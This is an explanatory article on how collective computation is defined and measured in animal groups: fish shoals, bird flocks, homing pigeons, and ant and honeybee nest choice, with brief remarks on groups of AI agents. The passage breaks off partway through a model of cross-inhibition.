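# How collective computation is measured in animal groups, and what carries over to groups of AI agents

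## When does a group compute something?

Collective behaviour is any pattern in a group that arises from interactions among its members, whether or not the pattern solves a problem. For example, people walking in opposite directions along a busy corridor form lanes as they step around one another. Biologists study such patterns in fish schools, bird flocks, insect colonies and monkey societies. Physicists study them too, because a flock turning together is mathematically similar to a magnet whose atoms line up. More recently, researchers have applied some of the same measures to groups of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read inputs, choose actions and sometimes exchange messages with other agents.

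Many of these researchers claim that some groups not only form patterns but also compute, meaning that the members gather information and combine it into a group-level output that the members or the group then use. This narrower process is usually called collective computation.

Suppose a strong wind pushes a crowd across an open square. The crowd moves in almost perfect order, but the order comes from the wind, and each person would have moved the same way alone. Suppose instead that an ant colony has lost its nest. Scouts find two cavities, one better than the other, and some hours later the whole colony lives in the better one. The ants never looked as orderly as the crowd, but the colony answered the question of which cavity was better, and it could have answered wrongly.

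### Measures of order and information

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed events with a few summary variables that change more slowly. Temperature, the usual example, reflects the average energy of the random motion of a gas's particles and leaves out each particle's path. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017), the evolutionary biologist Jessica Flack stresses two properties of a good coarse-graining. The summary loses detail but in principle adds nothing from outside, and it integrates over the parts, as an average does. Lossless file compression does not qualify because it only removes redundancy.

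An order parameter is a coarse-graining taken to the limit, one number that says how aligned or agreed a group is. For animals on the move the common choice is the length of the average heading vector. Draw for each of the n animals an arrow of length 1 in the direction of its heading, and call the arrows u₁ to uₙ. Then

Φ = |u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ| / n

Four fish that all head north have Φ = 1. If two head north and two head south, their headings cancel and Φ = 0. If two head north and two head east, Φ is about 0.71. A school that circles steadily around an empty centre also has Φ near 0, so a low value does not always mean disorder.

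Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A colony's choice between two nests has an entropy of 1 bit if each nest is equally likely, the same as a coin toss, and about 0.47 bits if the colony chooses the left nest nine times in ten.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

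I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the better nest goes on the left or the right. If the colony always picks the better nest, its choice carries 1 bit about the nest's position. If it picks correctly nine times in ten on either side, the figure is about 0.53 bits. A colony that goes left every time carries none, however united it is. (With few trials, chance alone tends to push such estimates above zero, so researchers compare them with shuffled data.)

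Mutual information comes closer than Φ to what people mean by answering a question, but it does not rule out a crowd that only drifts with the wind. If the wind blows from each of the four compass points equally often, and the crowd always drifts downwind, the crowd's heading carries 2 bits of information about the wind's direction. A colony that always chooses the better of two nests carries at most 1 bit in its choice about which nest is better.

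### Accumulation, aggregation and reading back

Flack and her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer give the most explicit account of what the crowd lacks. They divide collective computation into two phases. During accumulation, each member acts somewhat like a sensor, gathering its own partial and noisy information about some regularity in the world. During aggregation, the members' decisions or signals combine into something at the level of the group. *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2014), which Flack and Krakauer co-wrote, gives three conditions for calling a group-level property the output of a computation. The property's values must have consequences for the group or its members. It must result from a coordinated series of interactions in which the members follow strategies. For given inputs, it must also settle to a stable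 value in a biologically relevant time.

The clearest measurement of the two phases comes from neurons. In *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making*, Daniels, Flack and Krakauer (2017) analysed recordings from a 169-channel electrode array, taken while the subject judged which way a pattern on a screen was moving. Early in a trial, a few cells already strongly favoured one decision, but predicting the choice well required pooling many cells, which substantially reduced the uncertainty. Later, the information became so redundant that the firing of one cell was enough to predict the choice. Flack finds counterparts of both phases among macaques, whose signals of submission summarise past fights and jointly encode which animals hold power. The neural result is stronger evidence for the phases because the subject's decision can be observed directly,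 but it cannot establish that animal groups work the same way.

In this account, unlike in a simple pooling of votes, members can respond to the aggregate. It changes more slowly than the behaviour that produced it, so members can treat it as a stable feature of their surroundings, estimate it, and adjust what they do. Flack calls this endogenous coarse-graining because the members do the summarising themselves. Scientists, by contrast, calculate the order parameter Φ, and a fish may respond to its neighbours' headings without ever estimating the average for the school. Flack (2012) argues in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* that an aggregate can feed back on the members only if they can estimate it reasonably well from the sample of behaviour they see and with the brains they have.

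Flack distinguishes degrees of this feedback. Downward causation is "apparent" when at least some members adjust to their estimates of a group property, even if those estimates are poor and disagree. It is "effective" when the property predicts the group's future and survives small disturbances, nearly all members use it, and their estimates largely agree. The phrase "downward causation" has long been contentious in philosophy, since a pattern has no substance apart from the things that make it up. Flack answers that the members do the causing, by responding to patterns they perceive. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret such cases. *How causal is “circular causality”?* contrasts a reductive reading, in which the large-scale pattern follows from the small-scale facts but only by tracing them step by step, with an anti-reductive one, in which the pattern constrains its parts.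 A researcher can measure whether members respond to an aggregate without taking a side in this dispute.

Flack's scheme has three variables, which are the state of the environment E, the behaviour of the members M, and the aggregate S. The members respond to E, their responses combine into S, and they then adjust their behaviour to their estimates of S. Error is the gap between the S that the group produces and the S that an observer with perfect information would compute. S may also depend little on E. Researchers can separate what E contributes to S from what the group's own dynamics contribute by using conditional mutual information (the information two variables share once the value of a third is fixed). In one of Flack's examples, a share price follows the firm's value only loosely and depends partly on what traders think of one another. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How Nature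 Solves Problems Through Computation*, Flack contrasts a computer program, written to produce a desired output, with an adaptive system, whose output may or may not suit its environment and at best improves over learning or evolutionary time.

*Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* (2020) shows how much work it takes to apply the scheme. It studies spider monkeys, which split into subgroups and rejoin all day, and treats the distribution of subgroup sizes as a possible output. Every 20 minutes, observers in Yucatán recorded which of 47 known monkeys were present in a subgroup, for a total of 5,780 scans over two years. For each pair, the researchers calculated how often monkey B was present in one scan given that A had been present in the scan before, and subtracted the frequency expected from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The difference estimated A's influence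 on B. They used these estimates to build simulated circuits in which a monkey stays or leaves once the total influence on it crosses a threshold. They then compared the resulting subgroup sizes with an index of fruit abundance using transfer entropy, which measures in bits how much one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past gives.

The researchers concluded that monkeys draw on several companions when they decide to stay or go, and that the resulting subgroup sizes make efficient use of short-lived food. They could also tune the circuits artificially until the subgroup sizes matched the fruit better than the real ones did. They attributed the real subgroups' poorer match to measurement error, constraints and a lag in adaptation. Another possible explanation is that subgroup size depends partly on something other than fruit, which would make fruit the wrong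 benchmark. The data on pulls between monkeys cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers chose fruit as the benchmark.

### How wide should the term be?

Other researchers use the language of computation far more freely. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) start from the resources a group has. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr (the problem, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm) and work upwards from the machinery. A group has more sensory information, possible states, ways to process information and possible actions than an individual. Some of these grow very quickly with group size. If each of ten birds can choose among four directions, the flock has 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions. Others grow in proportion to group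 size. When n members make uncorrelated errors of variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, so its precision is proportional to n.

On this view, the wisdom of crowds, shared vigilance, division of labour and cultural learning all come from greater computational resources, which groups can use only to the extent that they overcome the difficulties of coordination and conflicts of interest. The view doesn't require a slow variable to form or any member to read one back. Pilgrim and colleagues also allow that problem-solving can emerge incidentally from selfish behaviour, as when animals that each seek cover behind the others bunch into a "selfish herd". This breadth is useful for comparing very different groups, but it also means that calling a group computational implies little more than that the group does something better than its members would alone, and researchers still have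 to specify what that is.

Marshall and Reina (2024), in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, make this point from the perspective of behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour fits animals to their environments. They argue that anyone who claims a group behaves optimally should state which quantity the group optimises, by what mechanism, and at what level natural selection acts. Starlings in a flock compete with one another, so whatever the flock does well must have evolved through advantages to individual birds. Selection on honeybees acts mainly on the colony, so it makes sense to say that their behaviour serves the group. A starling flock might still combine information in a way that benefits its members, but a biologist would need further evidence to say that flocking evolved because it benefits the flock as a whole.

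What counts as a mistake depends on which quantity matters to the group. Researchers took from psychology the assumption that a group should trade speed against accuracy. A laboratory subject is rewarded for being right, but a colony lives in the nest it picks and benefits according to that nest's quality. Choosing the slightly worse of two excellent nests is an error if the standard is accuracy, but it does the colony almost no harm. For social insects, Marshall and Reina also consider cohesion, since a colony that splits between two sites has a problem even if most of its workers chose well.

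### The objection that everything computes

Every account so far faces a deeper objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited list of states and rules for moving between them. His argument relies on labelling the system's states after the fact. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) restates it using a rock, whose successive arrangements of atoms can be paired with the successive steps of any computation. If such a pairing is enough for computing, then the ant colony computes, but so do the crowd, the square and the wind.

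Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, reply that the claim that everything is computation is either false or trivial. If every physical process counts, "computation" just means "physical process". This rebuts the claim, but how to distinguish systems that compute from those that don't is still debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) opens with the question of what separates a rock from a calculator. In *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a 2024 book that proposes an answer, Kersten (2026) observes that the intuitive distinction is harder to justify than it looks.

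One reply is that the rock's labels fit only a single history and don't show what the rock would have done given a different input. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about a wall, whose jostling molecules don't give independent outputs in response to distinct inputs, so relabelling them doesn't create answers. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) similarly requires the physical organisation to preserve the steps of the abstract process. A ball that is merely rolling is not a logic gate, but it can be one in a suitable arrangement of walls and collisions.

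Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, make the idea of a mapping exact. Let g be one step of an abstract machine and f the corresponding stretch of physical change. An encoding φ assigns to each machine state y a set of physical states, with no overlap between the sets. The physical system emulates the machine if, for every y,

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

The condition is that if we encode a state and let the physical system run, it always ends up in one of the physical states that represent the right answer. Engineers choose the encoding φ before they build a laptop, but nobody chose one for an ant colony, so the scientist has to infer or impose it, and many different encodings, often infinitely many, will satisfy the condition. Wolpert and Korbel propose limiting how hard the encoding and decoding may be, because if someone needs a giant look-up table to read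 the answer off a rock, the computation was done in the table. They admit that asking which single computation a natural system performs is still ill-posed.

This remaining ambiguity about what a system computes matters more to biologists than the rock example does. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a device that performs the logical operation AND or the operation OR, depending on how its downstream user interprets the output. Suppose the device's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. It computes AND if high voltage stands for "true", and OR if low voltage does. Similarly, if the darker of two cavities always has the narrower entrance, a colony that moves into it may be choosing darkness or a narrow entrance. An experimenter can find out which by varying darkness and entrance width separately, but not by watching the unaltered choice, however often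 it is repeated.

Horsman and colleagues settle the ambiguity by asking who uses the system. They hold that a physical system computes only if something encodes a problem into it and decodes the result. This user need not be human or conscious, and observers can test whether one is present. They cite the honeybee's waggle dance, which biologists accepted as communication only after long debate over whether other bees decode it. By this definition, Flack's macaques are both parts of the system and its users. The definition has an odd consequence for the teams of human "computers" who each did small repetitive sums before electronic machines. The workers were parts of the machine, and the users were the people who set the problem and read the answer.

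### Four working tests

The tests that follow are a synthesis of these arguments; none of the authors proposes them as a set.

1. The output tracks a relevant input. When the input changes, the output changes with it, by more than chance would produce.
2. The tracking depends on interaction. It weakens when the members cannot affect one another.
3. An error has a definition. Some standard, independent of what the group actually did, separates better outputs from worse ones.
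4. Something uses the output. The members, the group or an outside party act differently because of it.

The tracking test is based on the requirement that a group would also have responded to other inputs that might have occurred. The interaction test follows Wolpert and Korbel, who propose measuring the collective part of a computation by cutting all communication among the parts and seeing how much the dynamics change. They note that this does not reveal what the system computes, so the test cannot stand alone. Flack's perfectly informed observer provides one standard of error, and asking Marshall and Reina's question about quantity helps avoid choosing the wrong standard. The requirement that a computation have a user comes from Horsman and colleagues, and from Lee and colleagues' condition that an output have consequences.

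The crowd in the square does well on tracking, since it carries 2 bits of information about the wind. It fails on interaction, because people separated by screens would still drift downwind. The crowd's heading also can't be wrong, and nobody in the crowd uses it. If a meteorologist on a rooftop reads the wind direction from the people below, the output has a user and a reading can be wrong. By the standard of Horsman and colleagues, the crowd has then perhaps become part of a measuring or computing system. It still fails the interaction test, because each person acts as a separate copy of the same instrument. The meteorologist could read the wind from one person, and the others only make the reading more precise.

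For the colony, tracking means that the ants still settle in the better nest after the experimenter has swapped the two nests' positions. Interaction is the harder test to pass, because the colony could end up in the better nest without collective computation if every ant visited both nests, compared them and walked to the better one. The experimenter therefore has to block contact between the ants, or remove their trails, and run the choice again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the majority ends up in the better nest in 90 trials out of 100 when the ants can interact and in 60 when they cannot. The information that the colony's choice carries about which nest is better then falls from about 0.53 bits to 0.03, so most of the tracking came from interaction. Isolation may also disturb ants in other ways, so a milder intervention that blocks one signal at a time gives stronger evidence.

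The colony makes an error if it moves into the worse cavity, provided that "worse" means worse for its survival and reproduction and not just lower in the experimenter's ranking. The whole colony, including workers that never inspected either site, uses the result by moving in and raising its brood there.

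## How shoals find shade and travelling groups average their errors

Travelling animals are useful for studying collective computation because an observer can often measure a group's error as an angle. A flock may choose a better direction than most of its birds would alone because the birds average their separate guesses, which is called the many-wrongs effect. A shoal of fish may also find the right direction when none of its members has a guess worth averaging. This is called emergent sensing. An observer can easily mistake either effect for the simpler case in which every animal follows one that knows the way.

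### Averaging and its limit

A 1907 study of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox found that the guesses, taken together, were very close to the true weight. In the 1960s, researchers studying birds and fish suggested that travelling groups gain accuracy in the same way, an idea that the biologist Andrew Simons revived in a 2004 article on "many wrongs". If each fish in a school has its own rough idea of the migratory direction, and the school moves in the average of these directions, some of the errors cancel.

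How much they cancel depends on how far the animals make the same mistakes. Suppose that animal i misjudges the correct direction by an angle eᵢ. Each animal's error averages zero over many trips and has variance σ², and the errors of any two animals have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The group's error is the sum of the N individual errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so the variance of the group's error is

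[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When ρ = 0, this is σ²/N, the result for independent errors. If each animal is typically wrong by σ = 20°, a group of 100 is typically wrong by 20°/√100 = 2°. If ρ = 0.25, the variance is 400 × 0.2575 = 103, and the group is wrong by about 10°. Those 100 animals do about as well as four independent ones. Adding more animals hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 10° here. The same limit applies to copies of one AI model, to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that every member shares, such as an inherited compass error.

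Animals travelling in a group can produce something close to an average of their preferred headings without any of them calculating it. In simulations reviewed in *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* (Berdahl, Kao and colleagues, 2018), each animal only has to balance its own preferred heading against the headings of its neighbours. The simulated groups navigate best when each animal gives its own preference little weight and when influence is spread evenly. But averaging is only useful if the preferences are fairly close together. If half a flock is bound for one island and half for another, the mean heading may lead out to sea. Both simulated and real groups tend to average when the disagreement is small and to pick one of the options when it is large.

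### The golden shiner experiment

Golden shiners are small freshwater fish that school and prefer dark water. Andrew Berdahl, Colin Torney and others in Iain Couzin's laboratory, then at Princeton, tested how well they find it. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes a tank with a moving field of light, bright at the edges and tapering to a dark centre. The researchers added small patches of darkness that moved at random, so the light at any one spot did not reliably show where the large dark area was. They filmed groups of between 1 and 256 fish and tracked them with computer vision software.

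A standard score for this task is the average darkness at the fish's positions divided by the average darkness they would have experienced on the same paths if the light at each point had stayed constant at its average over time. Without the division, fish that just stayed in an often-dark part of the tank would seem to be tracking the shade.

National Geographic's *the real wisdom of the crowds* (2013) calls single shiners "laughably bad" at following gradients. Performance rose sharply once groups covered a large enough area, and according to the University of Bristol's *The effective collective*, it continued to rise up to 256 fish. In the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing*, Couzin's team reports that individual fish were largely incapable of detecting the gradient, whatever the size of their group. The individual tracks did not support the obvious explanation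 that each fish had a faint sense of which way the water got darker and that larger groups averaged these impressions better.

What the fish did do was swim faster in bright light and slower in dim light. In the model of this behaviour, a fish's speed s rises in a straight line with the local brightness L, which runs from 0 to 1:

s = s_min + L(s_max − s_min)

A lone fish that follows this rule will linger in any shade it enters, but it will not turn towards nearby shade, because the rule does not include direction.

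The same rule steers a shoal. Suppose the shoal is swimming north with its western side in dimmer water. The fish on that side slow down, while those on the eastern side stay at full speed. Shiners are attracted to their neighbours, so the faster fish turn towards the slower ones and the whole shoal turns west, into the shade. To take invented numbers, a rigid row one metre wide, with one end moving at 8 cm per second and the other at 12, would turn by about 2.3° every second, though a real shoal is much looser. Slowing down also packs the fish more densely, which makes the dark region even more attractive to the others.

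This mechanism is probably one reason group size matters. A small group sits almost entirely in one level of light, so its two sides swim at nearly the same speed, and one of the random patches can easily turn it the wrong way. A wide group compares light levels over a greater distance. The comparison exists only in the differences in speed across the shoal, and no single fish makes it.

The experiment is strong evidence that interaction helps the fish track shade. Isolation may disturb schooling fish, as it may ants, but comparing small shoals with large ones avoids most of this problem. The tracks of individual fish also show a mechanism that would produce the result.

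Rummy-nose tetras solve the same task differently. Their acceleration towards darker water depends more on the local light gradient than on their neighbours, and they outperform shiners. Adding fish also helps only up to a point, because a school wider than the dark area can't all fit inside it. This is probably why slightly larger shiners, tested in schools of 16 to 128, did no better in the bigger schools.

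Simulations by Couzin's group give at least a theoretical answer to Marshall and Reina's question about the level at which selection acts. The simulated individuals were rewarded only for their own success, and rules of this kind evolved without selection for the good of the shoal.

### Flocks in the wild

The largest field test of the many-wrongs effect comes from weather radar. Swallows and martins around North America's Great Lakes leave their overnight roosts at dawn in flocks so large that they appear on radar as expanding rings. In *The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds*, Morford, Lewin and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,577 flock tracks from 12 stations over 23 years. They estimated each flock's size from the strength and area of its echo, and measured its error as the angle between its heading and the average heading of all flocks, roughly south-east.

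Larger flocks had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.067, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship). The spread of headings, measured as a circular standard deviation, fell from 81.7° in the smallest quarter of flocks to 70.4° in the largest. The relationship held after correcting for wind and season, and it also appeared late in the year, when nearly all the birds were tree swallows. Accuracy improved fastest with size among the smaller flocks, as the many-wrongs effect predicts.

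The size of the remaining error is harder to explain by simple averaging. Most of these flocks contained between 1,000 and 10,000 birds. If 1,000 birds each made an independent error of about 80°, their average would be off by only a few degrees, so most of the spread must come from something the birds in a flock share. Wind seems to explain little of it, since subtracting its effect left the spread about as wide. Some flocks may have been heading somewhere other than the wintering grounds that morning, since the birds use these roosts before migration as well as during it. Morford and colleagues think averaging is the likely cause of the trend but do not rule out other mechanisms.

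Whooping cranes apparently use one of those other mechanisms, following experienced birds. The first generation of one reintroduced population learned its migration route by following an ultralight aircraft. In that population, accuracy rose with the age of the oldest bird in the group and not with the number of birds. Berdahl and colleagues point out that averaging would predict the reverse.

Salmon return to their home streams more accurately in years when more fish are migrating. This could reflect averaging in the open sea, majority choices where rivers fork, or emergent sensing of a river's scent near its mouth. Counts of returning fish cannot distinguish between these explanations.

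### What naive pigeons add

Researchers have more control with homing pigeons, because they can choose which birds fly together and where they start. Early releases gave conflicting results on whether flocks home better than single birds, partly because observers recorded only the direction in which the birds vanished and how long they took to get home. In later studies with GPS loggers, flocks usually flew straighter routes than single birds.

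In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro published an experiment in which pigeons passed a route home from bird to bird. One pigeon flew home alone 12 times from a site 8.4 km away. A naive bird then joined it for 12 flights, after which the experienced bird left and another naive bird took its place, and so on for five generations. They ran ten chains and compared them with nine birds that always flew alone and six pairs that never changed. Efficiency was the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown. It dropped whenever a naive bird joined, but by the end the chains had reached 0.92, against 0.83 for the solo birds and 0.85 for the fixed pairs. This made the chains' routes about a kilometre shorter than the solo birds'.

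Sasaki and Biro proposed that replacing an experienced bird with a naive one helps because naive birds introduce new variations, and the pair keeps the good ones and discards the bad. *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* (Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues, 2021) examined this by counting every stretch of a flight that strayed more than 300 m from the previous route as exploration. On a new pair's first flight together, the naive bird started 70.5% of the exploratory stretches. From the second flight on, the two birds started them about equally often. Pairs in the chains spent 32.9% of their flights exploring, compared with 15.7% for solo birds and 29.3% for fixed pairs. The newcomer's arrival therefore seems to set both birds searching again.

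Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, asked whether the birds need to judge routes. They took the settled routes of the solo birds and combined them in simulated chains under seven rules. In the simplest, a pair's new route was the plain average of its members' routes. In others, the experienced bird or the one with the better route had more influence. All seven rules improved the routes over the generations, but only plain averaging matched both the efficiency of the real chains and the nearly equal influence of the two birds in each pair. Three of the rules that required birds to recognise a better route produced significantly more efficient routes than the real pigeons flew.

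These results are compatible. The model describes the route a pair settles on, not the moment-to-moment decisions that lead there, and a naive bird helps averaging because its errors are independent of its partner's. However, the match with averaging means only that the analysis found no difference, and missing flights left just seven chains in the last generation. Pigeons may also care less about distance than about recognising landmarks and getting home safely, which would make route efficiency an imperfect measure of error.

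Averaging in a chain is less effective than averaging in a flock. Each new bird contributes half of its pair's route, so after five generations the newest bird accounts for 1/2 of the route, the two before it for 1/4 and 1/8, and the first two for 1/16 each. If the birds' errors were independent, these weights would make the route about as accurate as the average of three birds with equal weights. Banerjee and colleagues estimated from the routes that the real chains performed like a flock of 2.1 birds.

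### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | An animal tested alone | As the group grows | What should remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Has a rough sense of direction | Error falls quickly, then levels off | Giving every member the same error |
| Emergent sensing | Has little or no sense of direction | Performance rises once the group spans different conditions | Giving every member the same reading at each moment |
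| Following one good navigator | A few animals do well and the rest poorly | Performance rises only if a better navigator joins | Removing the navigator |

One experiment with the shiners, based on the last column, would be to brighten and dim the light evenly over the whole shoal. The fish should then change speed but have no reason to turn.

Telling averaging apart from following is harder, because a larger group is more likely to contain a good navigator. Suppose one bird in 50 knows the route and the others always follow it. A flock of 10 has an 18% chance of including such a bird, and a flock of 100 has an 87% chance. Even without averaging, accuracy would rise with flock size and then level off, much as in the radar data. The best remedy is to test each animal alone first. If the group then does better than its best member, following that member cannot be the whole explanation. If researchers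 cannot test the animals alone, they can at least compare the effects of group size and experience, as in the study of cranes.

### When larger groups do no better

*Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons* reports that larger flocks took longer to choose a direction home but did not choose better ones. The time rose roughly in line with the number of distinct pairs in the flock, which is 10 for five birds and 45 for ten. This would make sense if the birds had to settle many disagreements before leaving.

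In the variance formula, correlated errors only stop groups from improving as they grow, but in majority votes they can make large groups worse than small ones. Suppose animals must choose between two paths, and each is equally likely to rely on a smell they all share or on its own view of the ground. The smell points to the right path 60% of the time. Each animal's view is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. One animal alone is right 70% of the time and a majority of three 72%, but a majority of 101 only about 61%. In the large group, the animals that rely on the smell nearly always decide the vote, so the group is wrong almost whenever the smell is.

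These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Couzin's group found when it modelled environments with several cues, some of them shared. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*, accuracy kept improving with group size in only a minority of these environments. Usually it peaked at a limited, and often small, group size.

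## How ants and honeybees choose a nest

When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants loses its nest, or a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the insects have to agree on a new home. In both cases a minority of workers, the scouts, inspect possible sites and recruit one another to those they find acceptable. The scouts commit to a site once their number there reaches a threshold, which biologists call a quorum. House-hunting suits the study of collective computation because experimenters can build the nests and make one better than another.

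### How an ant colony moves

*Temnothorax* ants are tiny and live in cavities such as rock crevices and hollow acorns. They prefer dark nests, which have fewer holes and so are easier to defend and to keep at the right temperature (Yong, 2013, *Madness of Crowds*).

A scout that accepts a cavity returns to the old nest and leads a single nestmate to the new one in what is called a tandem run. The follower learns the route, inspects the cavity and may then lead a tandem run of its own. Ants wait longer before recruiting to a poor site than to a good one, so support builds faster at the good one. Once the number of ants inside a site reaches the quorum, scouts stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them. Carrying moves *Temnothorax* nestmates about three times as fast, according to *Migration control*. Stephen Pratt and colleagues found in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective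 decision-making during colony emigration* (2002) that only a third of a colony's workers recruit. These workers carry the other, passive workers to the new nest.

*Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that ants must bump into one another to sense a quorum, and that the threshold depends on an ant's experience. An ant that has led a few tandem runs will switch to carrying at a lower population than one that starts by carrying. After its first carrying trip, a scout makes shorter visits and no longer checks the population. It keeps carrying nestmates even if an experimenter empties the new nest. The ants therefore estimate an aggregate, the nest's population, and act on it, as in Flack's account, but only until they commit to the nest.

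A quorum can also combine information without much recruitment. In *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, colonies chose between a nest of constant, mediocre quality and one that alternated between good and poor. Both were so close to the old nest that scouts probably found them unaided, and at least half of the 44 emigrations involved no tandem runs. Ants accumulated faster in the mediocre nest when the changing nest was good a quarter of the time, but faster in the changing nest when it was good half the time. The changing nest was also ahead when it was good three quarters of the time, though that difference was not statistically significant. A likely explanation is that ants leave a nest sooner when it is poor, so the number inside reflects its average quality.

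### How a honeybee swarm moves

In spring, several thousand honeybee workers leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. A scout that has found a promising cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure of eight whose straight runs indicate the direction and distance of the site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too.

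Scouts dance more for better sites, but each scout dances less after every visit, until it stops. Suppose a scout performs 90 dance circuits after its first visit to an excellent site, and 15 fewer after each later visit. It will perform 315 in total. A scout that starts with 45 circuits for a mediocre site, and declines at the same rate, will perform only 90. This decline turns a twofold difference in the first dance into a 3.5-fold difference in the total. It also lets the swarm abandon a site whose main advantage was that scouts found it early.

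A swarm can start preparing to fly while its dancers still disagree. Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes, and found that preparations began once some 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one box, even if bees were still dancing for the other. In an experiment published in 2004, they offered each of four swarms one nest box on one occasion and five boxes close together on another. The five boxes spread the scouts out, so it took longer for any one box to attract enough scouts (a quorum), and the swarms took much longer to prepare for take-off. Because delaying the quorum also delayed the response, this experiment is better evidence that swarms use a quorum than the counts alone.

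Scouts that have sensed a quorum return to the cluster and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. The whole swarm then flies to the chosen site.

### Speed against accuracy

The quorum size determines how much evidence a colony collects before it commits. In a simple model, scouts vote one after another for one of two sites. Each votes for the better site with probability p = 0.6, independently of the others, and the first site to receive k votes wins.

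A scout can vote this well without comparing the sites. Suppose it is equally likely to find either one, accepts the better site on 60% of visits and the worse on 40%, and keeps searching after each rejection. The first site it accepts will then be the better one 60% of the time.

The better site wins if it receives its kth vote while the other site has j votes, where j is less than k. Adding up these cases gives the colony's accuracy:

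P(k) = Σ C(k − 1 + j, j) pᵏ(1 − p)ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

Here C(k − 1 + j, j) is the number of orders in which the earlier votes could have arrived. For k = 3, the sum is 0.6³ × (1 + 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4²), or about 0.68.

| Votes needed to win (k) | Chance of choosing the better site | Average number of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 68% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 81% | 15.8 |

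Raising the threshold from one vote to three adds about eight percentage points of accuracy and takes three extra votes. Raising it from five to ten adds another eight points but takes more than eight extra votes. The gains are smaller if the scouts share errors, as travelling animals often do. The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with a delay. The colony should wait for three votes if choosing the worse site does as much harm as a delay of 50 votes, but accept the first vote if it does only as much harm as a delay of ten.

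*Temnothorax albipennis* colonies adjust in the direction this model suggests. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues compared colonies that had to move in harsh conditions with colonies in benign ones in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (2003). The colonies in harsh conditions chose faster and discriminated less between nests. They had found all the alternatives before they began to move, so the extra mistakes came from poorer judgement and not from failing to find the better nest. The ants also use lower quorums in harsh conditions.

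A lower quorum shortens the decision, but it also speeds up the move. In *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants*, Franks, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2008) distinguish the quorum's role in pooling information from its role in carrying out the choice. Ants switch to the faster carrying once they reach a quorum, so a lower threshold gets the colony under cover sooner even if the scouts have already found the best nest. Colonies may therefore lower the quorum partly to move sooner.

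### Stop signals between rival scouts

Honeybee scouts can also reduce support for a rival site. A scout butts a dancing bee with its head and gives a brief vibration, known as a stop signal. The dancer rarely reacts at once, but repeated signals make it more likely to stop dancing.

Seeley (2011) and five colleagues studied these signals on an island without natural nesting cavities. They brought two swarms there, one at a time, and offered each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow, then filmed the dancers and followed them with a microphone. While the swarms were still choosing, the dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once piping had begun, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the scouts of each colour.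 At that stage the signals seem to shut down dancing for both boxes, which helps ensure that all the scouts are with the cluster when it leaves.

Two more swarms had only one box to consider. During the decision phase, 26% of their 38 dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers when there were two boxes. This supports the idea that the signals mostly pass between scouts for rival boxes.

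The evidence that stop signals end dances comes from their timing, because the researchers did not add or block any signals. In 109 dances recorded on three other swarms, the 525 stop signals came disproportionately near the end, even in long dances. If signals and endings had both just become more likely as a dance went on, the long dances should already have received many signals by their midpoint. The choice between identical boxes had no wrong answer, so it could show how a swarm reaches agreement but not whether stop signals make the swarm more accurate.

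### How inhibition breaks a deadlock

The value of stop signals is clearest when two sites are equally good. Let a and b be the fractions of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u = 1 − a − b be the fraction not committed to either. A standard model of cross-inhibition, in which supporters of each option suppress supporters of the other, is

da/dt = γu − αa + ρau − σab

db/dt = γu − αb + ρbu − σab

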